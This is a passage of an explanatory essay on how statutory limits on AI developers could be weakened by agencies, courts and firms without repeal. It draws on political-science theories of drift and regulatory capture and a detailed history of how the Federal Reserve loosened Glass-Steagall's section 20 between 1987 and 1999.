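# How durable are legal restrictions on AI developers? Weakening by agencies and courts, and the record of financial regulation

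## How can a law be weakened without being repealed?

A statutory restriction, meaning a limit on firms that a legislature has written into law, can lose its practical effect without any change to its text. Officials may interpret it more narrowly than their predecessors did, exempt firms from it, or stop enforcing it, and courts may let them. This loss of effect can be called erosion. The usual American example is the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated commercial from investment banking and had lost much of its force before Congress repealed its main provisions in 1999. Legislatures in the United States and the European Union have now begun to restrict AI developers, and anyone assessing how effective those restrictions will be in ten years has to consider erosion as well as repeal.

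### From the text to the practice

Suppose Congress forbids companies to release a "frontier model" until an outside laboratory has tested it for dangerous abilities. Congress defines a frontier model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, and sets the threshold at 10^26. It also creates an agency with the power to fill in the details (lawyers call this delegation) and to exempt models that pose no significant risk.

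The agency will probably start with a rule, also called a regulation. The rule might settle how to count operations when a company trains a model in several stages. A US agency usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite public comment and answer serious objections before the rule takes effect. The finished rule binds companies much as the act does, and the agency has to follow the same procedure to undo it.

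An agency can also weaken a law by issuing guidance, which takes less work than changing a rule. Guidance is a letter, manual or page of questions and answers that explains how the agency understands the law. It has no binding force of its own and usually needs no public comment, but companies plan around it because it shows them what the agency won't act against.

Agencies also make decisions about single firms. A license permits a firm in advance to do something the law otherwise forbids. An exemption releases a firm, or a class of firms, from a duty that would otherwise apply. All of this matters only if someone inspects, investigates and brings cases, and agencies never have enough staff to do that for every breach.

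Courts get involved last, and only when someone sues. The plaintiff needs standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own. A company that has to pay for tests has such an injury almost automatically, but a member of the public who fears a slightly more dangerous model often does not. The judge must then decide what the statute means. Under a practice called deference, judges accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even if they would have read it differently. The US Supreme Court ended this practice for federal agencies in 2024.

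### Seven routes

The seven routes below weaken a restriction without changing its text. They don't include open amendment or repeal, in which legislators vote on the record to change the text and opponents know when to object.

The simplest way for an agency or a court to weaken a law without repealing it is to redefine its words so that they permit more than before. Suppose a law requires companies to test an AI model before they release it. The agency enforcing the law might decide that a company "releases" a model only when it publishes the model's files, so the company could sell access over the internet without testing the model.

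An agency can weaken a law by granting exemptions that the law itself allows. For example, it might exempt every AI model whose developer has signed a voluntary safety pledge. Because legislators wrote this power into the law, its use may not raise concern until most firms are exempt.

Case-by-case approval weakens a law more slowly. Each decision concerns one firm and one set of facts, but the next applicant cites it to support a slightly bolder request. For example, an agency might let one developer replace the full test with a two-day version because its new model differs little from its last one. Three years later, all developers might be requesting and receiving the two-day version.

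Officials can weaken a restriction without reinterpreting it by not enforcing it. For example, the agency might never hire anyone able to check a developer's count of its training compute.

Firms can also weaken a law by restructuring until they fall outside its definition of who is covered. For example, a developer could stop a training run just short of 10^26 operations and transfer the model to a subsidiary, which would continue the training as a new project.

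Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Had a state passed the invented act, Congress could forbid states to regulate the testing of AI models, and the act would stay in the state's code with nothing left to govern. (Congress does vote here, but on a different text. The state legislature has repealed nothing.)

Finally, a fixed rule can lose its effect as technology changes. If a law covers only models trained with more than a set amount of compute, developers could learn to get the same abilities from a tenth of the compute. Dangerous models would then fall below the threshold, even if no agency or court had weakened the law.

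### Drift, conversion and layering

Political scientists classify the same events by what happens to the old rule. Much of their vocabulary comes from a dispute about welfare programs. By the early 2000s, most scholars held that welfare states had survived the attacks of the previous decades, because legislatures had made few fundamental cuts. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, agreed that most American programs had resisted formal cuts but argued that they were protecting people less. Scholars who looked only for new legislation had missed most of this change, because it happened as jobs and families changed, opponents blocked attempts to update the programs, and employers altered the benefits they provided under public rules.

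Drift means failing to update a law. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the example of the US minimum wage, which isn't linked to inflation and so loses value every year that Congress does nothing. Those who want it lower need only prevent a vote. Conversion means redirecting an existing rule to a purpose its makers did not intend. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 against business trusts "in restraint of trade", and corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organizing restrained trade too. Layering means adding new rules on top of old ones that nobody can remove. For example, conservatives in Europe who could not dismantle public pensions added voluntary private ones alongside them. This example comes from Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, which also names a fourth type, displacement, in which new rules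 replace old ones.

The seven routes fit these terms roughly, and they differ in what it would take to restore the restriction.

| Route | Who acts | Nearest term | What would restore the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefining a term | Agency or court | Conversion | A new reading, or a court ruling against the current one |
| Using exemption authority | Agency | Conversion | Withdrawal of the exemption |
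| Approving case by case | Agency | Conversion | Refusals from now on; firms will defend the approvals they hold |
| Non-enforcement | Agency, its political superiors, or legislators who cut its budget | Drift | Staff, money and officials willing to bring cases |
| Restructuring by firms | Firms | Drift | A wider definition, by rule or by statute |
| Preemption | Congress, a federal agency or a court | Layering | Federal repeal, or a court ruling that narrows the federal law |
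| A changed world | Nobody in particular | Drift | An update by whoever has the power to make one |

Real cases combine these routes. In 1974 Congress passed ERISA, a law on workplace benefits, with a little-noticed clause that preempted state regulation of health plans financed directly by employers. Until then, states had had sole authority over private health insurance. As Hacker recounts, corporations restructured by rushing to set up exempt plans, and afterwards they only had to block Congress from updating the clause. Neither step required a majority, and the result stayed in place for decades.

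In both Hacker's account and Mahoney and Thelen's, the way a law is weakened depends on two conditions: how hard its text is to change, and how much discretion the people who apply it have. The accounts disagree about the case that matters most for an American agency, in which the legislature is deadlocked and discretion is wide. Hacker expects conversion, reasoning that people who cannot change the law will change how it is applied. Mahoney and Thelen expect drift, reasoning that anyone strong enough to veto a repeal can usually veto a new interpretation as well.

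For US federal agencies, Hacker's assumption looks closer to the truth. A group of senators that can block a repeal usually can't stop an agency from issuing guidance. To overturn the guidance, they would need to pass a law, which would face the same obstacles that made the original law hard to repeal. The courts are then the main check, but they can act only if someone with standing sues.

### Whose wishes count

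In the study of legislatures, "drift" can also mean bureaucratic drift, in which agency officials follow their own preferences instead of the legislators'. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987) treat the political control of agencies as a principal-agent problem, because legislators delegate tasks to officials who may have different goals and are hard to monitor. Legislators can respond with oversight (monitoring, rewards, punishments) or with procedures that the agency must follow. In a passage quoted on the summary site Wikisum, the three scholars observe that such procedures shift part of the cost of enforcement from politicians to constituents and the courts. This means that the procedures work best for groups that can afford lawyers.

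An agency can also weaken a law by obeying a new majority. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle drew attention to this problem, which they called coalitional drift, in 1989. The majority that passed the act loses office, and its successors want less of it. They could repeal the act, but *A Race for the Regs*, a study of US federal rulemaking, points to what may be an easier course: using oversight and the agency's budget to change how the law is carried out. Shielding the agency from later legislators protects against coalitional drift but also leaves the agency freer to follow its own preferences.

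It can be hard to tell from outside whether Congress has lost control of an agency or the agency fears Congress so much that it complies without open pressure. An article on the Federal Trade Commission in the Cato Institute's archive points out that few hearings and little visible supervision fit both explanations equally well.

### Why industry tends to win in quiet places

If an exemption from the invented act would save three developers several hundred million dollars and expose everyone else to a small extra risk, each developer would have good reason to pay specialists to argue for it for as long as it takes. Hardly anyone else would have reason to read the proposal. The public's greater numbers can make up for this in an election or a well-reported vote, but they rarely do in a proceeding about how to count training operations, because few people know about it and fewer can follow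 it.

Welfare programs show the reverse pattern. A cut to public pensions hurts a large, organized group that notices at once, which was the standard explanation for why the programs survived. Hacker adds that policies last longer when they benefit organized groups or lead people to make long-term plans around them. A restriction on an industry is weak on both counts at first, since its costs fall on a few firms and its benefits are spread thin. It might still gain defenders, such as the testing laboratories in the invented act, whose income would depend on it.

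Regulatory capture is the idea that agencies come to serve the firms they oversee. The economist George Stigler argued a strong version of it in 1971, saying that an industry typically acquires its regulation and has it run mainly for its own benefit. The idea is older than that. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' federal regulator. "The part of wisdom is not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it," he wrote. He reasoned that courts had already limited the commission's functions, that its supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that its existence satisfied the public.

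Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, warn against relying on Olney's letter. The letter is evidence of what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, but it does not show that the commission went on to favor the railroads. Carpenter and Moss make a similar complaint about Stigler, who proposed to infer a regulation's true purpose from who gains by it. Every regulation moves money, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

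Under their own definition, capture occurs when regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. To prove capture, an investigator must first state what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence or argument could refute. The investigator must then show that policy moved away from that standard toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of the shift. They concede that such a demanding test will miss some real cases.

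The test matters most where officials and firms agree for separate reasons. If the invented agency exempts small models after its own scientists find the tests useless, developers will be delighted, but the agency may have done nothing improper. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, makes the general point that an agency's decisions can match an industry's wishes for several reasons, including a real overlap between public and private interests. The public interest is notoriously hard to define, but he suggests in ProMarket, an online publication on economics and politics, that one possible yardstick is the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That yardstick suits the study of erosion well, since erosion concerns how far practice has moved from the act.

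Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with none, and strong when the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the regulation. A restriction that has lost some of its force may therefore still be well worth keeping.

### Reinterpretation in the other direction

Officials can use their discretion to tighten a law as well as loosen it. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 created the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which was deliberately made weak so that the provision would pass Congress. The commission's officials worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and courts read the act broadly. According to the political scientist Robert Lieberman, whose account Mahoney and Thelen draw on, this produced one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in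 the world. Anyone who objects to an agency interpreting an AI law narrowly because legislators never agreed to that reading should, for consistency, be somewhat uneasy about this case too.

Loosening a law does not always defeat its purpose. Legislators cannot foresee every situation, and a test that made sense for one generation of models may be a pointless expense for the next. They have often included a power to grant exemptions for that reason. Mahoney and Thelen distinguish people who break the letter of a rule to keep its spirit from people who exploit the letter against the spirit. An agency that accepts a better test than the one named in the act does the first, and a developer that splits its training run between subsidiaries to avoid the act's requirements does the second.

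Legislators can guard against hostile reinterpretation by fixing everything in the text and leaving officials no discretion, but a fixed number can lose its effect as circumstances change. An abstract for Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Seminar in Political Economy* describes a formal model in which delegation to autonomous agencies, combined with supermajority requirements in the legislature, makes policy less vulnerable to outside change. Better algorithms will weaken a compute threshold that only Congress can change, but if an agency can change the threshold, developers can lobby that agency.

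## How did the Glass-Steagall Act lose force before its repeal?

The Glass-Steagall Act separated commercial banking, which is taking deposits and making loans, from investment banking, which is helping companies and governments raise money by selling stocks and bonds. An investment bank may underwrite a new issue, buying it and reselling it to investors, or deal in securities, trading them with its own money. In the 1920s many large American banks did both commercial and investment banking, usually through an affiliate, a separate company under the same ownership.

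After the 1929 crash and the bank failures that followed, Senate investigators reported that banks had used their affiliates to speculate in the banks' own stock and to unload securities on depositors who wanted neutral advice. Congress responded with the Banking Act of 1933. *The Glass-Steagall Act*, a 2016 Congressional Research Service report, says the law at first strictly separated commercial and investment banking. J.P. Morgan & Co. had to split, with the commercial bank keeping the name and some of the partners leaving to start an investment bank, Morgan Stanley. Yet in 1998, with the law's main provisions still in force, the Federal Reserve let a single company own both Citibank and Salomon Smith Barney, one of the largest investment banks.

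### Four sections and an undefined word

The separation rested on four sections of the act. (The wording of section 32 below includes changes that Congress made in 1935.)

| Section | What it prohibited | Key words | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Underwriting and dealing by national banks, which hold a federal charter | A bank "shall not underwrite any issue of securities" | Exception for government bonds |
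| 21 | Deposit-taking by securities firms | "to any extent whatever" | From 1935, an explicit exception for whatever section 16 allowed |
| 20 | Affiliation between a securities firm and a bank in the Federal Reserve System | "engaged principally" | No definition of "principally"; no power to grant exemptions |
| 32 | Sharing of directors, officers or employees between such a bank and a securities firm | "primarily engaged" | No definition of "primarily"; the Federal Reserve Board could exempt "limited classes of cases" |

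The exception in section 16 covers federal bonds and the general debts of states and cities. Bankers call these "eligible" securities. Almost everything else, including corporate stocks and bonds, is "ineligible".

Sections 16 and 21 came close to an outright ban, but Section 20 let an affiliate do some underwriting as long as it was not "engaged principally" in it. Congress never defined the phrase, which could mean that underwriting was the affiliate's largest activity, brought in more than half of its revenue, or was merely a substantial part of its business.

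Congress knew that "principally" was a weak word. A draft of section 21 had also said "engaged principally", according to the Second Circuit's *Securities Industry Association v. Board of Governors of Federal Reserve System* (1988), a federal appeals ruling on section 20. Senator Robert Bulkley proposed deleting "principally" from section 21 because the great investment houses ran so many businesses that investment banking might not be their principal one. The same doubt applied to section 20, but the word stayed there. Senator Carter Glass wanted to abolish affiliates altogether, but the Senate committee settled for separating them from banks "as far as possible".

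Congress let the Federal Reserve Board grant exemptions from section 32 but not from section 20. The Board could still achieve much the same result as an exemption from section 20 by deciding what "principally" meant in that section.

### What agencies learned in court

For decades the Board did not let banks sell shares in pooled investment funds to the public. In 1962 Congress moved supervision of this business to the Comptroller of the Currency, the official who charters national banks, without changing the underlying law. The Comptroller changed the rules the next year, and in 1965 he approved a plan by First National City Bank of New York (later Citibank) to pool its customers' money and invest it in stocks. Customers put in between $10,000 and $500,000 and received redeemable units, much like shares in a mutual fund.

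The mutual fund industry sued and won in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Investment Company Institute v. Camp* (1971). The justices held that the fund companies had standing because the Comptroller had exposed them to new competition. Glass-Steagall therefore had a rich industry with a reason to enforce it and a right to go to court, which many restrictions lack. Justice Harlan pointed out in dissent that nothing in the act or its history showed any concern for protecting competitors.

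The Court held that units in the fund were securities and that the bank was issuing and selling them, which sections 16 and 21 forbade. The Court saw dangers beyond a bank losing its own money on stocks. A bank might make unsound loans to rescue its fund or to help the companies whose stock the fund held. It might give its depositors biased advice, and they might lose confidence in the bank if the fund did badly. Judges in later cases called these dangers the "subtle hazards" and checked whether new bank activities posed them.

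The most useful part of the opinion for agencies concerned procedure. The U.S. Supreme Court said that judges should give "great weight" to any reasonable reading of a statute by the agency in charge of it. But the Comptroller had issued his regulation without an opinion interpreting the law, and his next report to Congress did not mention Glass-Steagall's prohibitions. His lawyers supplied the reasoning only after the case began, and the Court refused to treat a lawyer's brief as an agency's interpretation. The justices warned that if an official considered the law only after acting, "the momentum generated by initial approval may seriously impair the enforcement" of the banking laws.

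An agency that wanted to permit more therefore had to explain its reasons in writing first. When the Federal Reserve Board approved securities affiliates in 1987, it issued a 120-page opinion.

Explaining a decision did not help a regulator where the statute was clear. In 1978 Bankers Trust, a New York bank, began finding buyers for its corporate customers' commercial paper, which is short-term debt that companies sell to investors instead of borrowing from a bank. The Federal Reserve Board decided that commercial paper was not a "security" under the act. The Securities Industry Association, the trade body for brokers and underwriters, challenged that decision. In *Securities Industry Association v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the Board because commercial paper fell within the plain language of the act.

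On the same day, the Court ruled for the Board in a second case. The Board had allowed a bank holding company (a company that owns banks) to buy the discount broker Charles Schwab. A discount broker carries out customers' orders and does not underwrite securities. The justices reasoned, in a passage the Second Circuit later quoted, that section 16 let banks provide this service themselves, which suggested that Congress had not worried about it.

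The Board also tried again with commercial paper. It now accepted that the paper was a security but, by interpreting a different word in the Act, concluded that Bankers Trust could still place it with investors for its customers. A district court disagreed, but the D.C. Circuit sided with the Board in its 1986 *Securities Industry Association* ruling, and Bankers Trust kept the business. The Board had reached nearly the same result it sought before losing on the word "security" about two years earlier.

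### The first limit, in 1987

The Board had already taken a step toward securities affiliates without much opposition. From 1978 it let bank holding companies own subsidiaries that dealt in government bonds. Banks could already do this themselves, and the Securities Industry Association did not sue. By the mid-1980s the largest holding companies wanted to add ineligible securities to these subsidiaries. J.P. Morgan proposed to keep the new activity below 15% of the subsidiary's business, and others proposed limits of 10% to 15%. J.P. Morgan's president told the Board that his company had set up its government-bond subsidiary partly to have one in place if the law changed.

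On April 30, 1987, the Board voted three to two to approve applications from Citicorp, J.P. Morgan and Bankers Trust, with its chairman, Paul Volcker, voting against. It approved four more applications in May. The companies' subsidiaries could then underwrite and deal in commercial paper, mortgage-backed securities and municipal revenue bonds, which a city repays from a particular source of income such as bridge tolls. The Board added securities backed by consumer debts later that year.

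In the spring of 1987, the Board issued the orders that set the 5% limit for underwriting and dealing, as its own later account confirms. Some accounts date this step to 1986, including *Cracking the Glass-Steagall Barriers* (Kwan, 1997), a short article for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. The article probably uses the earlier date because the Board reached a preliminary decision about Bankers Trust at the end of 1986.

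The Board had to interpret two terms in section 20 to approve the applications. It first decided that "securities" meant only ineligible securities, so trading in government bonds did not count. Otherwise the applications would have failed at once, because the subsidiaries did nothing except trade securities. It then decided that a firm was "engaged principally" in underwriting and dealing if these activities were a substantial part of its business, and that anything below 5% to 10% of revenue was not substantial.

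The Board set two caps at 5%, the bottom of that range. One limited the share of a subsidiary's revenue that could come from ineligible securities over two years, and the other limited the subsidiary's share of the national market in each type of ineligible security. The Board also required "firewalls" between the subsidiary and its sister bank. As Kwan describes them, the bank could not lend to help people buy what the subsidiary was underwriting, the two could not share officers or directors, and neither could market the other's services.

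In August 1987, Congress passed a moratorium that barred federal agencies from authorizing such activities between March 6, 1987, and March 1, 1988. The Board had anticipated this and written its orders so that they could be delayed. Congress did not extend the moratorium, and the appeals court ruled three weeks before it expired.

### What the Second Circuit decided

The securities industry had gone to court to have the approvals thrown out, and the banks had gone to have the caps raised or removed. The judges treated each of the Board's three decisions (on "securities", on "engaged principally" and on market share) differently.

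The Second Circuit found the word "securities" ambiguous because the act referred to securities in different terms in different places. The judges would normally have deferred to the Board on an ambiguous term. But in 1936 the Board had used its exemption power under section 32 to exempt people who dealt in federal bonds, which it would have had no reason to do if "securities" had never included those bonds. The Board's 120-page opinion did not discuss this exemption, so the court refused to give the Board full deference and went through the history itself to interpret the word.

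The judges ultimately agreed with the Board. They found that Congress had worried about speculative securities but had trusted government bonds enough to let banks trade them without limit. The government had relied on banks to help sell its bonds during the First World War. The judges saw little sense in letting a bank trade federal bonds freely while forbidding its affiliate to specialize in them.

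The record also contained evidence against this reading. When Senator Huey Long asked Glass whether he would mind an affiliate that handled only government bonds, Glass replied, "I am objecting to affiliates altogether." The judges took him to mean affiliates that did what banks could not. They also noted that Glass had backed a 1935 proposal to let commercial banks underwrite securities again, which made his speeches a poor guide. Their conclusion is reasonable, but it does not follow from the words of section 20.

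The judges deferred to the Board on the meaning of "engaged principally". They called the phrase "intrinsically ambiguous" and found that the Board had not contradicted any earlier position, so they asked only whether its reading was reasonable. The banks argued that section 20 allowed more underwriting than section 32, citing *Board of Governors v. Agnew* (1947). In that case the Supreme Court had read "primarily engaged" in section 32 to mean substantially engaged, and had suggested that "principally" meant something different. The securities industry replied that section 20 covered any firm whose regular business included underwriting.

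The Second Circuit rejected both arguments. If "principally" meant "chiefly", it observed, a bank could affiliate with Merrill Lynch, then one of the country's largest investment banks, and the Congress of 1933 could not have wanted that. The judges then deferred twice more, to the range of 5% to 10% and to the choice of 5% within it. (Courts no longer defer in this way, so a similar case today might come out differently.)

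The judges struck down only the market-share cap in the orders, because they found nothing in section 20 to support it. The words "engaged principally" concern what a firm does with its own time and money, not its share of the national market. Congress had feared that securities losses would make banks insolvent, and a cap on market share did not reduce that risk. Witnesses had told Congress that banks were taking over more of the bond business (their share of new issues more than doubled between 1927 and 1930), but Congress did nothing about market share. The Board said it used market share as a proxy for sales volume, which firms could inflate, but the judges found no proof that one tracked the other.

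This removed the only cap that did not rise with the size of the subsidiary. If American companies issued $200 billion of a certain type of bond in a year, the market-share rule would have limited each subsidiary to $10 billion, regardless of its other business, while the revenue rule set no fixed amount.

### What the percentages allowed

The revenue rule limited a subsidiary's revenue from ineligible securities, *I*, to a fraction *p* of its total revenue, *E* + *I*, where *E* was its eligible revenue. The subsidiary could therefore earn at most *pE* / (1 − *p*) from ineligible securities. With $400 million of eligible revenue and a 5% limit, that is 0.05 × 400 / 0.95, or about $21 million.

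| Limit | Maximum ineligible revenue with $400 million of eligible revenue | With $1 billion of eligible revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (1987) | $21 million | $53 million |
| 10% (1989) | $44 million | $111 million |
| 25% (1996) | $133 million | $333 million |

Raising the limit from 5% to 25% of total revenue multiplied the permitted ineligible revenue by more than six, because ineligible revenue also counts toward the total. The table also shows that a subsidiary could raise its own dollar ceiling without permission by enlarging its eligible business. A subsidiary with $1 billion of eligible revenue could earn almost as much from ineligible securities under the 10% limit as one with $400 million could under the 25% limit. A holding company could achieve part of this growth in eligible revenue by moving government-bond trading from its bank to the subsidiary.

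One applicant, the California company Security Pacific, objected to this feature. It argued that its New York rivals would have bigger government-bond businesses and therefore more room for ineligible securities. The Second Circuit declined to adjust the limit in response, but it did rule that a holding company could not add together the revenues of several affiliates to dilute the share that came from ineligible securities.

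How much corporate underwriting bank subsidiaries could do depended on the market for federal debt, which was small when Congress wrote the act. The Federal Reserve Board's *Revenue Limit on Bank-Ineligible Activities of Subsidiaries of Bank Holding Companies* (1996), the order that set the 25% limit, notes that the federal government ran a surplus in the years before Glass-Steagall and had little debt to trade. Most affiliates of that period could not have earned much from government bonds. By the 1990s, trading in federal debt produced a substantial part of the largest subsidiaries' eligible revenue, which let them do more corporate underwriting within the limit.

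### From 5% to 25%

In 1989 the Board let five holding companies underwrite and deal in all kinds of debt and equity, including corporate stock, and raised the revenue limit to 10%. A federal appeals court upheld the wider powers in 1990. In 1993 the Board offered an alternative way to calculate the percentage that corrected for changes in interest rates. This method required expensive systems, so only five subsidiaries were using it by 1996.

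In 1996 the Board also made the limit easier to meet without changing the percentage, by counting interest on most investment-grade bonds (those issued by borrowers with good credit ratings) as eligible revenue. A subsidiary at the 10% limit might have $400 million of eligible revenue and $44 million of ineligible revenue. If $10 million of the ineligible revenue was interest on these bonds, reclassifying it would let the subsidiary earn about $11 million more from ineligible business without breaching the limit.

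The Board proposed the 25% limit in July 1996, adopted it on December 20 and put it into effect the following March. It still took "principally" to mean "substantially" but decided that 10% had been too low a threshold for "substantially." Officials gave three main reasons. Corporate stocks and risky bonds earned higher fees than the securities the Board had allowed in 1987, so the same amount of activity produced more ineligible revenue. Competition had cut brokerage commissions, which counted as eligible revenue. Changes in interest rates had reduced what subsidiaries earned on government bonds compared with other securities.

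These changes were real, and the Federal Reserve Board noted that no opponent had disputed them. They justify some increase in the cap, but the order contains no calculation showing why it should be 25%. The Board had also partly created the first reason itself. In 1989 it let subsidiaries into a more lucrative business, and the extra revenue pushed them toward the cap. The Board then cited that revenue as a reason to raise the cap. This is close to the momentum that the Supreme Court had warned about in 1971.

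The Board received 42 comments on the proposal, 34 of them in favor. Banks and their trade groups sent 26 of the comments, and several banks asked for a limit of about 49%. The Securities Industry Association objected that 25% of a firm's activity was substantial by any ordinary meaning and that the new limit could let banks affiliate with the country's largest investment banks. Seven of the association's members wrote to the Board to disagree with it.

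On the meaning of "substantial", the Board answered that a firm with 75% of its activity in other areas was not necessarily "engaged principally" in the remaining 25%. It added that New York's banking regulator had used the same figure for a similar state law. It replied that the objection about the largest investment banks was another form of the market-share test, which the Second Circuit had struck down. It argued that the affiliates of the 1920s were a better comparison. Data on them were "sketchy", but the Board thought that securities firms earning over 25% of their income from underwriting and dealing had been common. One of its examples was the firm in the *Agnew* case, which had earned between 26% and 40% of its revenue from underwriting in 1943, a range that started just above the new limit. In that case the Board had treated such a firm as "primarily engaged" in underwriting, and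 the Supreme Court had accepted its reading of "primarily".

The new limit was harder to reconcile with the 1988 decision. The Second Circuit had held that section 20 must set "a hard and fast limit" somewhere, had accepted 5% to 10%, and had written that "there is no room for adjustment" beyond it. One commenter told the Federal Reserve Board that the ruling prevented it from changing the limit. The Board cited a Supreme Court decision from earlier in 1996, under which an agency could abandon an old reading and still receive deference if the change was not "sudden and unexplained". The 10% ceiling was therefore much less permanent than the judges' language suggested, because they had deferred to the Board and upheld the ceiling as a reasonable reading, and an agency could later adopt a different reasonable one.

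The Board did acknowledge that it could not raise the limit to 100%, even if it found that securities affiliates posed almost no risk to banks, because Congress had already decided that a bank could not affiliate with a firm whose principal activity was underwriting and dealing.

The Board relaxed the other barriers at about the same time. In October 1996 it let a bank and its securities affiliate share some directors and officers, market each other's services and trade more kinds of assets between them. When it announced the 25% limit, it said it would generally use the same figure for section 32, where it had followed an informal guideline of 10% since the 1950s. In August 1997 it replaced most of the remaining firewalls with a shorter list of operating standards.

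### Citicorp, Travelers and the repeal

By the end of 1996, bank holding companies had 41 of these subsidiaries, and 23 of them could underwrite and deal in every kind of security. According to Kwan, two of the ten largest underwriters of American corporate debt in the first half of 1996 were bank affiliates. The subsidiaries had done less well in stocks, where a firm needs research and sales staff that take years to assemble. The most active subsidiaries were already near the 10% limit.

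Kwan expected the higher limit to make it practical for banks to buy established securities firms, which the 10% limit had made impossible or unattractive. In April 1997, a month after the new limit took effect, Bankers Trust agreed to buy the investment bank Alex. Brown.

A year later Citicorp, which owned Citibank, announced a merger with Travelers Group, which owned insurance companies and Salomon Smith Barney. The Federal Reserve approved the deal in September 1998. By then the group could keep Salomon Smith Barney under section 20 as long as the firm's ineligible revenue stayed within the 25% limit. The insurance business was a bigger obstacle, because the Bank Holding Company Act, a separate law from 1956, did not let a bank's parent company underwrite most kinds of insurance. That law gave a new bank holding company two years, extendable by up to three more, to sell whatever it could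 not lawfully keep. Citigroup, the merged company, therefore had at most five years to sell its insurers or get the law changed.

In November 1999 Congress passed the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which repealed sections 20 and 32 of the Glass-Steagall Act and let banks, securities firms and insurers belong to the same group. Sections 16 and 21 stayed in force, so a bank that takes deposits still may not underwrite corporate stock itself.

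The Congressional Research Service reports that some critics blame the repeal for causing or worsening the 2008 financial crisis. Others reply that the issues Glass-Steagall addressed were not a significant cause, and that separating commercial and investment banking would have made the crisis harder to manage.

### Bank pressure or a changed market?

Arthur Wilmarth, a law professor who has written at length about the act, argues that regulators opened loopholes under pressure from the large banks, but that the banks still needed Congress to get everything they wanted. The orders of 1987 to 1996 fit this account in several respects. Banks applied for the orders and submitted most of the comments on the 25% limit, and the Board steadily loosened its reading of the act over the decade.

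But the Board also refused the banks much of what they wanted. It set the revenue limit at 5% when they had asked for 10% to 15%, rejected the reading of "principally" that would have allowed almost half of revenue, and imposed a market-share cap that they had to sue to remove. In 1996 it took action against Swiss Bank Corporation for exceeding the revenue limit.

Federal Reserve officials also had their own reasons to think the separation was a mistake. In the 1996 order, the Board cited research on the 1920s that found that bonds underwritten by bank affiliates had performed at least as well as those underwritten by independent investment banks. Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture requires evidence that industry pressure, rather than this belief, caused the shift, and the orders alone are not enough to establish which did.

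The other explanation starts with changes in the market. The Congressional Research Service attributes the erosion of the act to changes in markets, in other statutes, and in how agencies and courts read the act. Glass-Steagall never stopped companies from borrowing in the securities markets instead of from banks, and as more of them did so, banks had more reason to follow their customers into the securities business. Kwan adds that lending and underwriting had come to need similar skills. Lenders and bond underwriters both have to judge whether a borrower will repay, and banks that packaged and sold their loans had already learned to find investors.

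Market change explains why banks wanted to enter the securities business and why many officials saw little harm in it, but not which parts of the act weakened. Many of the same banks, in the same markets, also sought to do more under sections 16 and 21, but the Supreme Court overruled regulators on those sections in 1971 and 1984 because the wording plainly ruled out the regulators' readings. The banks made their largest gains under section 20, because the act did not define that section's key word and judges deferred to the agency's definition.

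This comparison is imperfect because banks might have pushed much harder against sections 16 and 21 if section 20 had not given them another way into the securities business. Plain wording also did not always restrict banks, since Bankers Trust kept its commercial paper business in the end, and the Comptroller was meanwhile interpreting "the business of banking" more broadly for banks themselves.

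Congress also contributed to the erosion. When enough members agreed in 1987, it stopped the Board within months by imposing a moratorium, but it chose not to renew the moratorium. Four of the five members who wrote to the Board about the 25% limit supported it. Bills to repeal the separation had meanwhile failed repeatedly, so for most of this period Congress could not agree either to defend section 20 or to remove it.

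Banks kept pressing for repeal under the 25% limit, because the Board could neither remove the limit nor let them into most of the insurance business. The Securities Industry Association had wrongly warned in 1996 that the 25% limit would leave banks with little reason to support a broader reform bill, since the Board would already have given them most of what they wanted. Even in its last years, section 20 kept a bank from owning an investment bank that earned most of its revenue from corporate stocks and bonds.

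## By what other routes did limits on finance give way?

The Federal Reserve loosened section 20 by reinterpreting one undefined word. Other limits on American finance weakened in ways that depended less on wording. The futures regulator exempted a whole new market, companies designed "nonbank banks" to fall just outside a definition, and agencies rewrote much of the Volcker Rule, which bans banks from trading for their own profit. However, another reinterpretation, of four words from 1863, went further than the Federal Reserve's reading of section 20.

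### "The business of banking"

National banks have only the powers that federal law gives them. Since 1863 these have included incidental powers "necessary to carry on the business of banking", a phrase followed by a list of five activities such as taking deposits and making loans. The same paragraph of the statute now contains the limits that Congress added in 1933, including section 16's ban on underwriting. It also provides that nothing in the paragraph "shall authorize" a bank to buy corporate stock for its own account.

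If the list of five was complete, banks could do little else. The Comptroller of the Currency treated the list as a set of examples and in 1990 let a subsidiary of NationsBank sell annuities. A customer who buys an annuity pays an insurance company now in return for a series of payments later. Variable Annuity Life Insurance Company (VALIC), which also sold annuities, sued and won in a federal appeals court.

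The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *NationsBank v. Variable Annuity Life Insurance Co.* (1995). Its main evidence that the five activities were only examples was a restriction on banks, the limits on their securities dealing. The justices reasoned that Congress would have had no reason to limit this dealing unless banks already had the power to do it. That power was not on the list, so it had to come from a broader power to carry on "the business of banking".

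VALIC also relied on a provision that lets national banks in towns of up to 5,000 people sell insurance, which suggests that banks elsewhere may not. The Court did not decide that point, because it accepted the Comptroller's view that annuities are investments, not insurance. VALIC objected that most states regulated annuities as insurance and that some annuities, like life insurance, depend on how long the customer lives. The justices replied that the classification was at least reasonable, which was enough under deference.

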